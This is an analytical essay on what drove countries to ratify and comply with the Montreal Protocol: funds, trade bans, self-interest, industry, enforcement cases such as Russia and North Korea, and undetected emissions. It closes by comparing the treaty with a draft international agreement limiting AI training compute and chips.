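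Money is a plausible reason for developing countries to ratify. The expert panel assumed that the 19 developing countries still outside would ratify, which suggests that they need to join to get full support for cutting HFCs. Those countries seem interested in the money. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Iran asked the panel in July 2026 about the developing countries that had not ratified, and the panel promised to check that its estimates included all of them.

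Money cannot explain why rich countries joined, since they provide it. The United States ratified the Kigali Amendment on 31 October 2022, within two weeks of Brazil, according to Overheid.nl. South Korea followed in January 2023. If it still keeps to its undertaking not to draw on the Fund, it joined with no payment and with the trade ban ten years away. The trade threat may still have mattered in 1992, when the stakes were different.

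The ban could still have influenced some of these decisions. An air-conditioner factory planned in 2023 may well be running in 2033, so its owner would want to know whether it could still import HFCs then. A distant ban also gives companies time to press their governments to ratify. But if the ban were the main reason, we would expect many more governments to have waited until closer to 2033, as importing countries seem to have done before the 1993 ban. Instead, 175 have joined more than six years early.

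Industry may also have helped, if companies that make or use newer refrigerants have the same commercial motives that DeSombre finds among American companies in the 1980s. Such motives would explain support in rich countries better than the Fund or the ban does. But this is an argument from analogy, and ratification dates cannot show how much companies influenced each government.

In July 2026, 25 parties to the Protocol had not ratified the Kigali Amendment. If the panel's count of 19 developing countries among them was up to date, about six were developed countries under the treaty's rules and so not eligible for money from the Fund. By October, two more parties had ratified, leaving 23.

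The years just before the ban begins in 2033 will test its effect better than the first ten years have. The remaining countries could already have joined for the money, for the climate or because their companies wanted it, but they haven't yet. If most of them ratify in 2031 and 2032, the approaching ban would be the obvious explanation. If they keep joining at the present rate, or stay out after the ban begins, we should give more weight to whatever has kept them out so far.

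## Would countries have joined without the payments and the bans?

Some governments probably would have joined without them. A country might want to protect its own people from ultraviolet radiation, or its companies might have substitutes to sell. A developing country could also join knowing that it would not have to cut anything for about ten years. Each of these motives can explain why some countries joined, but no single one explains why all of them did.

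### Protecting their own people

The United States is the clearest case of a country with its own reasons to act. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the country led on ozone but rejected the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases because of each treaty's expected costs and benefits for Americans.

| Estimated effect on the United States | Benefits ($ billion) | Costs ($ billion) | Net ($ billion) |
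|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Same cuts, made by the US alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Same cuts, made by the US alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the ozone figures at the time, in 1985 dollars. Sunstein worked out the Kyoto figures, in 1990 dollars, from research by economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

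On the EPA's figures, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had cut them. The estimated benefits of acting alone were 65 times the costs, so the United States would still have gained if the EPA had overstated the benefits tenfold.

Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer. The EPA expected ozone loss to cause more than five million American skin cancer deaths by 2165, and expected halving CFCs to reduce that number to 200,000. An estimate covering nearly 180 years depends heavily on the weight given to people not yet born. Sunstein also gives a rough estimate of the worldwide net gain through 2060, about $900 billion. That is far less than the EPA's figure for the United States alone, and the shorter period must be part of the reason.

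To explain why the United States joined, though, what officials believed matters more than whether they were right. Some in the Reagan administration wanted only a freeze on CFCs. According to Sunstein, a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the argument by finding that the benefits far outweighed the costs. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, also concludes that economic arguments played a significant role in the decision to lead.

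The United States still needed other countries, because acting alone would only have delayed the damage to the ozone layer. The EPA expected the layer to shrink by 15.7 per cent by 2050 with no controls, and by 10.4 per cent if only the United States cut back. By 2100, it expected losses of 50 and 49 per cent respectively, compared with 1.2 per cent under the treaty.

Other countries' cooperation was therefore worth another $2.2 trillion to the United States, which gave it a strong reason to pay developing countries to join and to threaten them with trade bans if they didn't. American self-interest may help explain why the payments and bans existed, but it doesn't mean they were unnecessary.

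The contrast with Kyoto partly supports Sunstein's view. By the table's figures, other countries would have had to threaten the United States with losses of at least $313 billion to make Kyoto worth joining. But Kyoto had no trade sanctions, so the two treaties differed both in what Americans stood to gain and in how they treated countries that stayed out. Comparing them can't show how much each difference mattered. The Kyoto figures are also disputable, since Sunstein notes that the benefits of cutting greenhouse gases grow dramatically if the calculation gives more weight to the future.

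Self-interest of this kind can also explain why Canada, New Zealand, Finland and Norway joined the United States in calling for strict controls. It explains the positions of Britain, France and Italy less well, because their people were exposed to the same radiation but their governments urged caution until late in the negotiations.

The idea that countries would have joined anyway fits developing countries worst. Sunstein thinks they did not see the cuts as worthwhile for their own sake and needed side payments. He suggests that some of them had little to gain because the skin cancer risk falls mainly on light-skinned people. Ozone loss can also cause cataracts and crop damage, which don't depend on skin colour, but a poor country's government might well have given these a low priority too.

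### Were countries cutting CFCs anyway?

If self-interest was enough to make countries cut CFCs, they should have started before the treaty required it. The economists Sandler and Murdoch tested this idea by looking at how much countries reduced their emissions in the late 1980s, and published their first results in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (1994).

The analysis starts from a theory in which each country decides how much to contribute to a public good, taking the others' contributions as given. Economists call this Nash behaviour. In this theory, richer countries contribute more, so the cuts should rise almost in a straight line with national income, after adjusting for how much each country cares about the problem.

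That is roughly what they found. National income and two measures of countries' preferences (political and civil freedom, and latitude) explained most of the variation in the cuts. In the published version, *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (Murdoch and Sandler 1997), freedom clearly mattered, but latitude mattered only marginally. The 1994 paper suggests that the treaty "may be more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation". It also applies the same method to a European treaty on sulphur emissions and gets a different pattern, so the method does not always find Nash behaviour.

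However, the data may be at fault. Wagner (2009), in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good?*, shows that most of the emissions figures were estimates used to fill gaps in the record, and that they overstated the cuts compared with what governments reported to UNEP. The estimation method also seems to have created a false link between income and cuts. If a database estimates a country's missing emissions from the size of its economy, large economies will tend to show large cuts whatever their governments did. When Wagner repeated the analysis with the UNEP figures, the straight-line relationship disappeared.

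Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, defend their data as the information policymakers had at the time. This better justifies using the data to study what governments believed about each other than what they did themselves, since a government could usually get better information about its own factories than an outside database contained. They have a stronger objection to the UNEP figures, which count CFCs that a company makes and stores, and so would understate the cuts in countries whose producers were stockpiling before they switched to substitutes.

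Even if Murdoch and Sandler are right about the early cuts, governments may have made them because they expected a treaty. Sunstein raises this possibility, although he relies on their work. Murdoch and Sandler's results also cover only the first few years, when most of the countries making large cuts were rich.

*The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason, 2002) estimates that without the treaty, world CFC production would have tripled over fifty years. The estimate projects forward a pattern from about 30 countries between 1976 and 1988, in which production rose with income until a country reached about $16,000 per person in 1986 dollars, then fell. Most of the cost of complying therefore fell on developing countries, which had the most growth to give up.

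The projection assumes that a country growing rich in 2010 would have wanted as many CFCs as one growing rich in 1980. Better substitutes would have reduced that demand, so the true increase might have been smaller. But the result fits the early cuts in rich countries, which were near or past the point where production starts to fall. A poor country had decades of rising demand ahead of it and would have needed some other reason to join.

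### Companies with substitutes to sell

In the 1970s an executive at DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told the US Senate that the link between CFCs and ozone loss was "purely speculative". In 1986 the company publicly supported an international freeze.

Sunstein says the reasons for this change are still unclear, but suggests several. The company was worried about its reputation, CFCs were not especially profitable, and American producers thought they could beat foreign rivals in the market for new chemicals. European officials suspected that the Americans had already developed substitutes in secret.

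Britain's chemical industry may explain why the government was slower to act. CFC exports earned Britain foreign currency, and Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest producers, had a strong influence on government policy. By 1990 ICI saw more clearly that it could make money from substitutes, and the European Community was calling for a complete phase-out. Commercial interests explain the European countries' behaviour better than health does, because the danger to health was already well known in 1987, whereas the companies' prospects had changed since then.

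Most countries had no such companies. A government in west Africa or the Caribbean had no patents on new refrigerants to protect, and its people would have to buy the expensive substitutes. If prices fell far enough, these countries would have switched anyway. But a country can switch without ratifying the treaty, so cheap substitutes make joining cheaper but don't by themselves give a government a reason to join.

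Industry support, which helped bring about the treaty, may also have depended on the trade ban. DuPont warned that as many countries as possible needed to take part, or other manufacturers would move production to countries outside the treaty. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* describes major American companies that were already patenting the next generation of chemicals and saw trade restrictions as part of what made the treaty useful to them.

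### The ten-year delay

China and India complained during the negotiations that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had used more than 90 per cent of its CFCs. The grace period was part of the answer, and it made joining almost free at first.

Countries readily join treaties that require nothing of them. More than 130 had ratified the Kyoto Protocol by the time Sunstein wrote, including China, which had no limits to meet under it. The ozone treaty gave developing countries extra time before its limits applied to them, and this delay is therefore a good explanation for why some of them joined before the London meeting of 1990.

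Only countries that the treaty classed as developing got the delay, so it can't explain why the rich countries and some eastern European ones joined. It also wasn't enough for China and India, which refused to join without money.

The ten-year delay also cannot explain when countries joined. Its terms were much the same in 1988 as in early 1993, when joining peaked, so something else must have changed. The delay made joining more attractive than it would have been with immediate limits, but a country outside the treaty had no limits to meet.

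The delay probably mattered most in combination with the trade ban, because a country that depended on imported CFCs had to join to be sure it could keep importing them for years.

### Did countries respond to one another?

If the ban worked as the tipping-point model suggests, a country should have been more likely to join once its trading partners had. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003) tested this in *Why Cooperate?* using a correlated probit, a statistical model of yes-or-no decisions in which one country's decision can depend on another's.

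They found little evidence that countries were influenced by what their largest trading partners did. They also rejected free riding as a motive for not ratifying, and concluded that most governments decided without regard to what others were doing.

This is the most direct statistical evidence against the idea that the trade ban brought countries in, but two things weaken it. First, most countries may have faced a similar threat. The United States and the European Community had both ratified by the end of 1988. If they were the main trading partners of most countries still outside, the threat would have varied little among those countries, and the analysis could have missed its effect.

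Opposite effects can also cancel out. Suppose a country's large neighbour joins. Free riding becomes 1 unit more attractive to the country because the ozone layer is safer, but 1 unit less attractive because the country would lose more trade by staying out. Its decision doesn't change, and a researcher would see no influence from the neighbour. Yet if the parties abolished the trade ban, the country would be more tempted to stay out. A finding of no free riding could therefore mean either that there was no temptation or that the ban had offset it.

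Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, studies when countries joined rather than whether they did. In his model, each government decides in every period whether to join, and the net benefit of membership grows over time. Each new member can lead others to join earlier or later. Wagner estimates the direction and strength of this effect from the dates countries ratified the Montreal Protocol, and does the same for European trade agreements and German investment treaties.

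Separating the effect of other members from the effect of time matters because cheaper substitutes could also produce a rush of ratifications. But it is hard to tell with this method whether one country's joining encourages the next through the trade ban or through a larger market for substitutes. Wagner uses simulations to compare possible mechanisms, and the results depend on how well the model describes what governments were thinking.

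*Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements* (Werth, Russo and Sanches, 2024), a more recent working paper, extends this kind of analysis to global environmental treaties between 1980 and 2020. Its model lets countries differ from one another, leave a treaty, and be unsure how much they will gain when others ratify. In its simulations, measures that give countries more reason to join as others do can bring every country in sooner. This supports the logic behind a trade ban, but simulations covering many treaties can't establish that the Montreal Protocol's ban had this effect.

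### Evidence from other treaties

All countries faced the same Protocol, so another option is to compare it with treaties that offered no money or had no trade restrictions. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022) reviews research of this kind.

The evidence on payments is fairly encouraging. One study, covering 220 treaties and 162 countries, found that countries were more likely to ratify treaties that gave developing countries financial or technical help. Another found the same for treaties with a fund. Stricter obligations discouraged countries, as we would expect, but a study of 200 agreements found that tougher monitoring and enforcement did not.

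The effect of funds is hard to measure because negotiators don't offer them at random. They may offer money where poor countries are most reluctant to join, which would make funds look less effective than they are. Or they may offer it where rich countries care most about the problem and are also pressing hard for ratification in other ways, which would make funds look more effective than they are.

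Trade restrictions have had less attention. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* examines 647 environmental agreements and finds that those restricting economic activities are later amended more often. It argues that such provisions can lead businesses in countries outside a treaty to press their governments to join. The same problem applies, since governments may be more willing to restrict trade under treaties they already expect to build on.

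The research that Bellelli and colleagues review also consistently finds that democracies ratify more environmental treaties, and an early study found this for two ozone agreements. This may help explain why some governments joined before others. It is less helpful in explaining why every state in the world eventually joined, since many are not democracies.

### Trade agreements that mention the Protocol

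Since 1994, some regional trade agreements have required members to control ozone-depleting chemicals or comply with the Protocol. *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023) identifies 44 such agreements, starting with the North American Free Trade Agreement and the common market for eastern and southern Africa.

They estimated how these agreements affected a country's chance of ratifying four of the Protocol's amendments in a given year. The ranges below come from two statistical methods.

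| Amendment | Increase in yearly chance of ratifying, per trade agreement | Further increase, per ozone clause |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | 36–45% | 22–30% |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 14–33% | 34–180% |
| Montreal, 1997 | 5–61% | 10–112% |
| Beijing, 1999 | 8–48% | 16–77% |

These are increases relative to the chance a country already had. If a country had a 20 per cent chance of ratifying the London Amendment in a given year, a clause that raised that chance by 30 per cent would bring it to 26 per cent.

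The ranges are wide because the estimates depend heavily on the method. The effect of the clauses was clearest with the method Lundberg and colleagues prefer, which accounts for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affect every country in the same year. The clauses did not exist until 1994, so they can only have influenced countries that were late to join the London and Copenhagen Amendments.

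Trade agreements seem to have sped up ratification of the Protocol, even when they had no clause about it. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that governments ratified because they did not want the Protocol's trade ban to reduce their gains from freer trade. If so, this is indirect evidence that the ban mattered. But a government that is opening up to the world may both sign trade agreements and ratify environmental treaties, without one causing the other.

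They also compared countries' use of the chemicals in the three years before and after they signed trade agreements, using 265 agreements. After a country signed an agreement with no ozone clause, its CFC use rose by about 980 tonnes (weighted by damage to ozone) relative to its limit under the treaty. Most countries were well below their limits, so the increase reduced their margin without putting them in breach. When the agreement had an ozone clause, CFC use fell relative to the limit.

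The clauses worked about as well whether or not a country could bring a formal dispute over them. If they worked because countries feared retaliation, we would expect the enforceable ones to work better. Lundberg and colleagues point out that countries below their limits had no reason to fear a dispute, and that the Protocol was binding anyway.

This is evidence that linking trade to an environmental treaty can help, but it is only weak evidence about the bans in Article 4 of the Protocol. Lundberg and colleagues did not estimate how ozone clauses affected joining the original 1987 treaty, because most countries had joined before any trade agreement had one. The Protocol's bans also covered the countries in their study whether or not they had signed a trade agreement, so the results measure what a clause adds to the bans, not what would happen without the bans.

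The clauses also apply a different kind of pressure from Article 4. They can put trade in many kinds of goods at risk, while Article 4 covers only the chemicals and a few related products. A government accepts a clause as part of a deal it wants, and may already be planning to ratify, whereas Article 4 applies to countries that never agreed to it.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

The trade bans and the Fund started between January 1990 and January 1993, while companies were bringing substitutes to market and the parties were tightening the limits. A government that joined in early 1993 may have been responding to any of these changes.

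The effects of the payments and the grace period are especially hard to separate, because the treaty offered both to the same group of countries. If developing countries joined faster than other countries with similar incomes, either could be the cause.

It would be useful to compare countries that depended on imported CFCs with countries that could supply themselves, because the export ban threatened the first group much more, while the Fund and cheaper substitutes were available to both. Suppose 40 importers and 10 self-sufficient countries are still outside the treaty in mid-1992, all eligible for payments. Over the next year, 24 of the importers (60 per cent) join, but only one of the self-sufficient countries (10 per cent) does. If the two groups had been joining at the same rate before, most of that gap would probably be due to the ban.

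The real numbers would be much messier. Few developing countries made their own CFCs, and those that did included China and India, which differed from a small island country in many other ways. It would be better to rank importers by how much they bought from parties and how easily they could have found another supplier. That would take detailed trade records from before 1993, but reporting was poor then.

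A researcher could isolate the effect of the payments by comparing developing countries below and above the limit of 0.3 kilograms per person. Before the London meeting, countries below the limit could expect the ten-year delay. After it, they could expect payments as well. Countries above the limit were entitled to neither, and both groups faced the trade ban if they stayed out. If countries below the limit began to join faster after London and those above it did not, the payments would be the most likely reason.

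This comparison also has problems. Few developing countries were above the limit, and they were probably richer and traded more than the rest, so the approaching export ban may have affected them differently. Some countries below the limit had joined before London, perhaps because they expected a fund, which would make the effect of the money look smaller than it was.

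## Did joining lead to compliance?

At first, joining the Protocol did not require a developing country to cut anything. China's use of CFCs and halons, weighted by the damage each does to ozone, rose from 46,600 tonnes in 1986 to 90,900 tonnes in 1994. China was a party for the last three of those eight years. The increase was allowed because China was still in its grace period and used only about a quarter of the per-person ceiling.

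The later record is much better. The treaty allowed Article 5 countries to use 65 per cent of their baseline amount of HCFCs in 2024. They used 35.9 per cent, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025). The limit fell to 32.5 per cent in 2025, and the Multilateral Fund's secretariat expected the countries to meet it.

These figures come from the governments themselves. Victor found that, in 1995, about half the parties had still not reported their data for 1993. But by the end of October 2025, 194 of the 198 parties had reported their data for 2024, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025). The Ozone Secretariat flagged 16 parties that year for possibly exceeding a limit.

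### How the parties handle a breach

The 1987 treaty contained almost nothing about breaches. Article 8 required the parties to work out a procedure later, and they adopted an interim version in 1990 and a permanent one in 1992.

Each party reports what it produced, imported and exported during the year. The Secretariat asks for an explanation if the amounts exceed the party's limits. If the party has not resolved the matter within three months, the case goes to the Implementation Committee, made up of ten governments, roughly half of them from developing countries. A party can also report another party, or itself. The Committee questions the government concerned and recommends a response, and the full meeting of the parties decides.

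The parties have a list of measures they can take: (A) help, such as money or technical advice, (B) a formal caution, and (C) the suspension of particular rights under the treaty, including the right to trade. Victor wrote in 1996 that the list seemed to have had no effect on how parties behaved, and predicted that it never would.

In its early years the Committee mostly tried to get missing data. In 1993 it asked nine countries to attend a meeting and explain why they had persistently failed to report. Six came, and five countries produced their data at the meeting or shortly before it. Victor concludes that embarrassment worked where complying was fairly easy, but he thinks the Fund's grants for collecting data made more difference for most developing countries.

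The parties could later take away the benefits that had helped persuade countries to join, and the threat of losing them worked on Mauritania. Under the 1994 rule on unreported baselines, the Committee recommended removing the country's Article 5 status, which would have ended both its payments and its later deadlines. Mauritania sent the baseline data within days, before the parties had voted.

This gave the parties no leverage over the countries that paid into the Fund. By the mid-1990s, contributors owed $119 million, or 22 per cent of what they had agreed to pay, and the Committee had never discussed the debt. Victor reports that the United States became less supportive of a strong procedure from 1990, partly because it did not want to be found in breach over its contributions.

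He also warns against using the threat too often. A group of developing countries that lost their funding might go back to making and using the chemicals outside the treaty, which is what the payments were meant to prevent.

### Russia

In 1995 Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine warned that they might miss the 1 January 1996 deadline to stop using CFCs, and Russia led a request for five more years. They had meant to take the request straight to the full meeting of the parties, but it went to the Committee, which treated it as five countries reporting their own breaches and considered each country's case separately.

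Russia was the hardest case. It made about 10 per cent of the world's ozone-depleting chemicals in 1992 and was the main supplier to its neighbours, according to the World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004). It could not draw on the Multilateral Fund, but the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a separate international fund, would pay if the Committee first approved Russia's plan. Russia had ignored repeated requests for its full baseline data, but it supplied the data once the Committee's approval depended on it.

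The parties settled the terms in December 1995. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*, Russia could keep exporting to former Soviet neighbours that the treaty did not class as developing countries, provided it made sure nobody re-exported the chemicals to other parties. Russia had to resolve any questions about its reports or actions with the Committee before it received more aid.

The limits on exports were weaker than they look. Victor notes that the text does not explicitly bar Russia from selling directly to developing countries, which could still buy CFCs for their own basic needs. Russian export controls were also lax. He suggests that the decision may have mattered more because it gave other governments grounds to refuse Russian chemicals at the border. Russia objected strongly, and the parties recorded a "consensus" with one dissent.

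A year later the parties formally found Russia in breach for 1996. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VIII/25* kept the aid conditional and recorded Russia's promise to report the supplier, recipient and quantity of the chemicals it traded.

The World Bank managed the GEF's money, which eventually came to about $52 million. The project first helped companies that used CFCs, such as makers of aerosols and refrigerators, but not CFC producers. This was a mistake, because users had little reason to switch while Russian CFCs stayed cheap and plentiful. The Bank therefore put together another package of about $27 million, from ten donor countries and part of the GEF grant, to compensate seven producers for closing down.

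While the donors were arranging this, production doubled:

| Year | Russian production (weighted tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 1998 | 14,196 |
| 1999 | 18,778 |
| 2000 | 28,975 |

Producers may have raised output between 1998 and 2000 to build up stocks to sell after the closure. The increase makes the deal look better than it was. The donors paid about 93 cents per kilogram of annual production shut down, based on output in 2000, but $1.90 based on output in 1998. The World Bank used the 2000 figure in its final count of the project's results.

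Russia stopped importing and exporting CFCs and halons in March 2000 and ended CFC production on 20 December, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/17*, although it had missed its targets for 1999 and 2000. The companies received their money only after donors had confirmation that the plants were shut, and the World Bank was to keep checking them for five years, as the environmental news site edie reports in *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*.

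Russia therefore stopped making CFCs almost exactly five years late, the extra time it had asked for in 1995. In return, the other parties got regular reports and plants that closed for good. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the money. The World Bank notes that many of the largest users of CFCs were already failing as Russian industry restructured, so demand would have fallen anyway. But it found that producers would keep supplying whatever demand was left unless somebody paid them to stop.

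### North Korea

The parties first formally suspended a member's right to trade in November 2025, thirty years after the Russian case. The suspension covered North Korea's trade in HCFCs.

North Korea had exceeded its HCFC limits in 2019, and in 2020 it agreed to a plan for returning to compliance. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12* compares its commitments with what it later reported, in tonnes weighted by damage to ozone:

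| Year | Production allowed | Production reported | Consumption allowed | Consumption reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24.80 | 24.81 | 58.00 | 58.03 |
| 2023 | 0 | 24.77 | 33.20 | 57.76 |
| 2024 | 17.9 | 21.61 | 50.7 | 51.43 |

The 2021 breach was tiny, and North Korean officials told the Secretariat in person that it was a calculation error. They never filed the correction that would have settled it. The 2023 breach was much more serious because North Korea had promised to stop production but had barely reduced it.

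The parties had cautioned North Korea in 2020, 2023 and 2024. The last caution, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/16*, warned that they might cut off its supply of HCFCs. In 2025, North Korea sent the Committee a representative, who blamed a "complete absence" of technology transfer and financial help. North Korea had said from the start that its plan depended on this help. The Fund had approved $23.6 million for the country by 2020, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXII/6*, but some of that money may not have been delivered.

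This is close to the situation the clause agreed in London was meant to cover, in which a country cannot comply because the money has not come. But several Committee members felt that North Korea had already received enough requests, reminders and cautions, and it had stopped replying. The parties approved the suspension without real discussion, at a meeting North Korea did not attend.

The suspension forbids all HCFC trade between North Korea and other parties. All but one or two states have ratified the amendments that cover HCFCs, so North Korea has almost no legal supplier left. It remains a party, and it can still trade in other chemicals.

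The country stands to lose imports equal to 58 per cent of its consumption. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. In 2024 the country consumed 51.43 tonnes and produced 21.61, so its net imports were 29.82 tonnes. Without them, its consumption would fall far below the limit, but its production would still be too high, and losing its foreign supply would give it a reason to produce more.

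The suspension lasts until North Korea returns to compliance or the parties decide otherwise. The Committee will judge compliance from the figures North Korea reports, so the country could in principle end the suspension by reporting lower numbers, even if they were false.

Israel's case at the same Committee meeting went very differently. Israel had used 4.33 tonnes of HCFCs in 2024 against a limit of 1.60, exceeding its limit by a far larger proportion than North Korea did that year. But it reported the breach itself, blamed the demands of armed conflict and said it was already working on a plan. The Committee asked to see the plan by March 2026. This was Israel's first appearance over the breach, whereas North Korea's case had run for five years. Even so, the contrast suggests that the parties punish countries more readily for failing to communicate about a breach than for the size of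 the breach.

### Smuggling

The procedure depends on governments knowing what crosses their borders. The phase-out made this harder because CFCs became scarce and expensive in rich countries while developing countries could still make them legally. Victor compares the value of some of the chemicals to that of illegal drugs.

In the 1990s, American customs officers found that smugglers often brought in newly made CFCs with papers describing them as recycled, because the treaty's limits do not count recycled chemicals.

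Smuggling also distorts the official figures. If a country officially consumes 70 tonnes and smugglers bring in another 10, it really consumes 80, but its government still reports 70 in good faith.

In 1997 the parties agreed on import and export licences to help curb illegal trade. They have since struggled to go further. In 2025 several delegations worried about extra paperwork and about linking licensing to compliance. According to the Ozone Secretariat, talks in November 2026 ended without agreement even on voluntary measures against illegal trade, and will continue in 2027.

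### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

Scientists found the most serious known violation since the phase-out by measuring the air, not through the reporting system.

The method compares the amount of a chemical in the atmosphere with the amount that would be there if nobody had released any more. Suppose the atmosphere holds 1,000 tonnes and sunlight destroys 2 per cent of it each year. Without new emissions, 980 tonnes will be left after a year. If scientists measure 990, somebody must have released 10 tonnes.

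The amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere, a chemical used mainly to make foam, had been falling steadily. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006. CFC-11 still leaks from old foam and refrigerators, which is legal, but the team concluded that leaks were unlikely to explain such a large rise and that somebody was probably making the chemical again.

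Measurements from remote stations can show that global emissions have risen, but finding the source requires stations close enough to detect plumes of polluted air. In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues used stations in South Korea and Japan, and models of the wind, to trace part of the increase to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They estimated that emissions there had risen by 7,000 tonnes a year, give or take 3,000, which was around half of the global increase. Nobody could locate the rest, partly because much of the world has no stations nearby.

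Emissions then fell quickly. In 2021 Montzka's team reported that global emissions had fallen by 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000, between 2018 and 2019. Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that emissions from eastern China had returned to roughly their pre-2013 level. The timing suggests that exposure, and the Chinese enforcement that followed, ended most of the new production.

The Secretariat could not have caught this by checking reports against limits, because the illegal production was not in the reports. Victor noted in 1996 that neither the Secretariat nor the Committee had ever formally challenged the truth of a country's data, although the Committee had the authority to check. Atmospheric detection can also be slow. About five years passed between the start of the increase and the publication of findings about it, and the measurements could identify a region but not a factory.

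### The HFC-23 gap

A similar discrepancy involving HFC-23 is still unexplained. This gas is mostly an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, which is used as a refrigerant and to make other chemicals. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Kigali Amendment requires parties to destroy it as far as practicable.

In 2023, measured emissions were 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes higher than reports could account for, equivalent to roughly 140 to 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The campaign group EIA says the gap raises concerns about compliance with the Kigali Amendment.

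The treaty's scientific panel attributes 30 to 50 per cent of the unexplained emissions to eastern China. China also accounted for 79 per cent of the HFC-23 that countries reported generating in 2023, so it is an obvious place to look. Its delegates told the 2025 meeting that they were working with scientists to find the sources. They also asked why other countries were not investigating their own emissions, and why the United States was delaying the publication of its data. They had reason to ask, because on the panel's estimate at least half of the unexplained emissions come from outside eastern China.

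The gap widened from around 2015, the year a UN scheme that had let factories earn carbon credits for destroying HFC-23 stopped providing a market for the credits. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel noted the coincidence in 2025 but called any link speculative, so the timing doesn't establish that factories stopped destroying the gas because nobody paid them to.

Some delegates noted that the parties had resolved the CFC-11 case faster, and feared that a long dispute would damage trust among the parties. In 2025 one delegation proposed asking the panels for more detail on eastern China, but others objected and the final text named no region. The decision in November 2026 was also mild. The parties did not find anyone in breach, but encouraged countries to voluntarily share emissions estimates based on atmospheric measurements and asked the scientific panel for more analysis.

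More monitoring stations would make it harder for a government to dispute where the gas comes from. The parties' advisers identified ten locations in the regions with the largest gaps in monitoring, and in 2025 the parties set aside $100,000 to assess possible sites. A year later they discussed who would run new stations, pay for them, share the data and accept liability, but they could not agree on the arrangements for host countries and adopted no decision. So large parts of the global South still have no station close enough to trace emissions like those from eastern China.

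## What would an AI agreement pay with, and what would it withhold?

No AI treaty yet pays countries to join and bans trade with those that stay out, but researchers have proposed most of the parts of such a treaty. Their proposals centre on AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large models. Like CFCs, chips are made in factories and shipped across borders, so governments can count them and block their sale.

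The proposal that looks most like a finished treaty is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its drafters say that they are not policymakers or well versed in international law, and that their numbers are guesses.

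### What the agreement would control

An AI agreement could limit training runs, chips, the machines that make chips, or finished models. Training gives a model its abilities, and researchers measure a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires countries to report those above 10²² in advance. The 10²⁴ limit is low. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the proposal, estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that amount.

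Training runs are hard to see from outside a building, so the draft also controls chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a declared site that inspectors monitor. An H100 can do 990 trillion operations a second. If the chips run at half that speed:

time to reach the limit = 10²⁴ ÷ (number of chips × 495 trillion)

Sixteen chips would take about four years, and 10,000 chips would take 56 hours. Inspectors can therefore ignore a very small cluster, but not a commercial data centre, even in a country that has never trained a leading model.

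The Protocol's formula for consumption would need changing. It covers one year's production and trade, but a chip works for several years, so inspectors would have to track the stock:

chips now = chips a year ago + production + imports − exports − chips destroyed

The draft counts a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, a rule much like the Protocol's on destroyed CFCs.

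The treaty would restrict chipmaking machines more tightly than chips. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but the treaty's agency would judge each machinery sale separately, considering the risk that the buyer will leave the treaty. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* commentary explains that chips last only a few years, but a country that joined, built a chip industry and then left could keep making them for much longer.

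Finished models pose a similar problem to refrigerators in the ozone treaty. A country could obey every limit on training and still import models trained outside the agreement. The draft has no import ban to prevent this.

### How the draft differs from the ozone treaty

| Provision | Ozone treaty | AI treaty draft |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | Production and consumption of listed chemicals | Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP |
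| Exports to non-parties | Parties must ban them | Agency normally refuses sales of chips and chipmaking machines |
| Imports from non-parties | Parties must ban the chemicals and some products | No rule |
| Non-parties that comply | Exempt from the bans | No general exemption |
| Developing countries | Ten extra years | Same deadlines as everyone else |
| Payments | Fund covers agreed incremental costs | Voluntary contributions only |
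| Tightening the limits | Two thirds of parties, with majorities of both rich and developing countries | Agency's head can act at once in urgent cases, but needs a council majority after 30 days |
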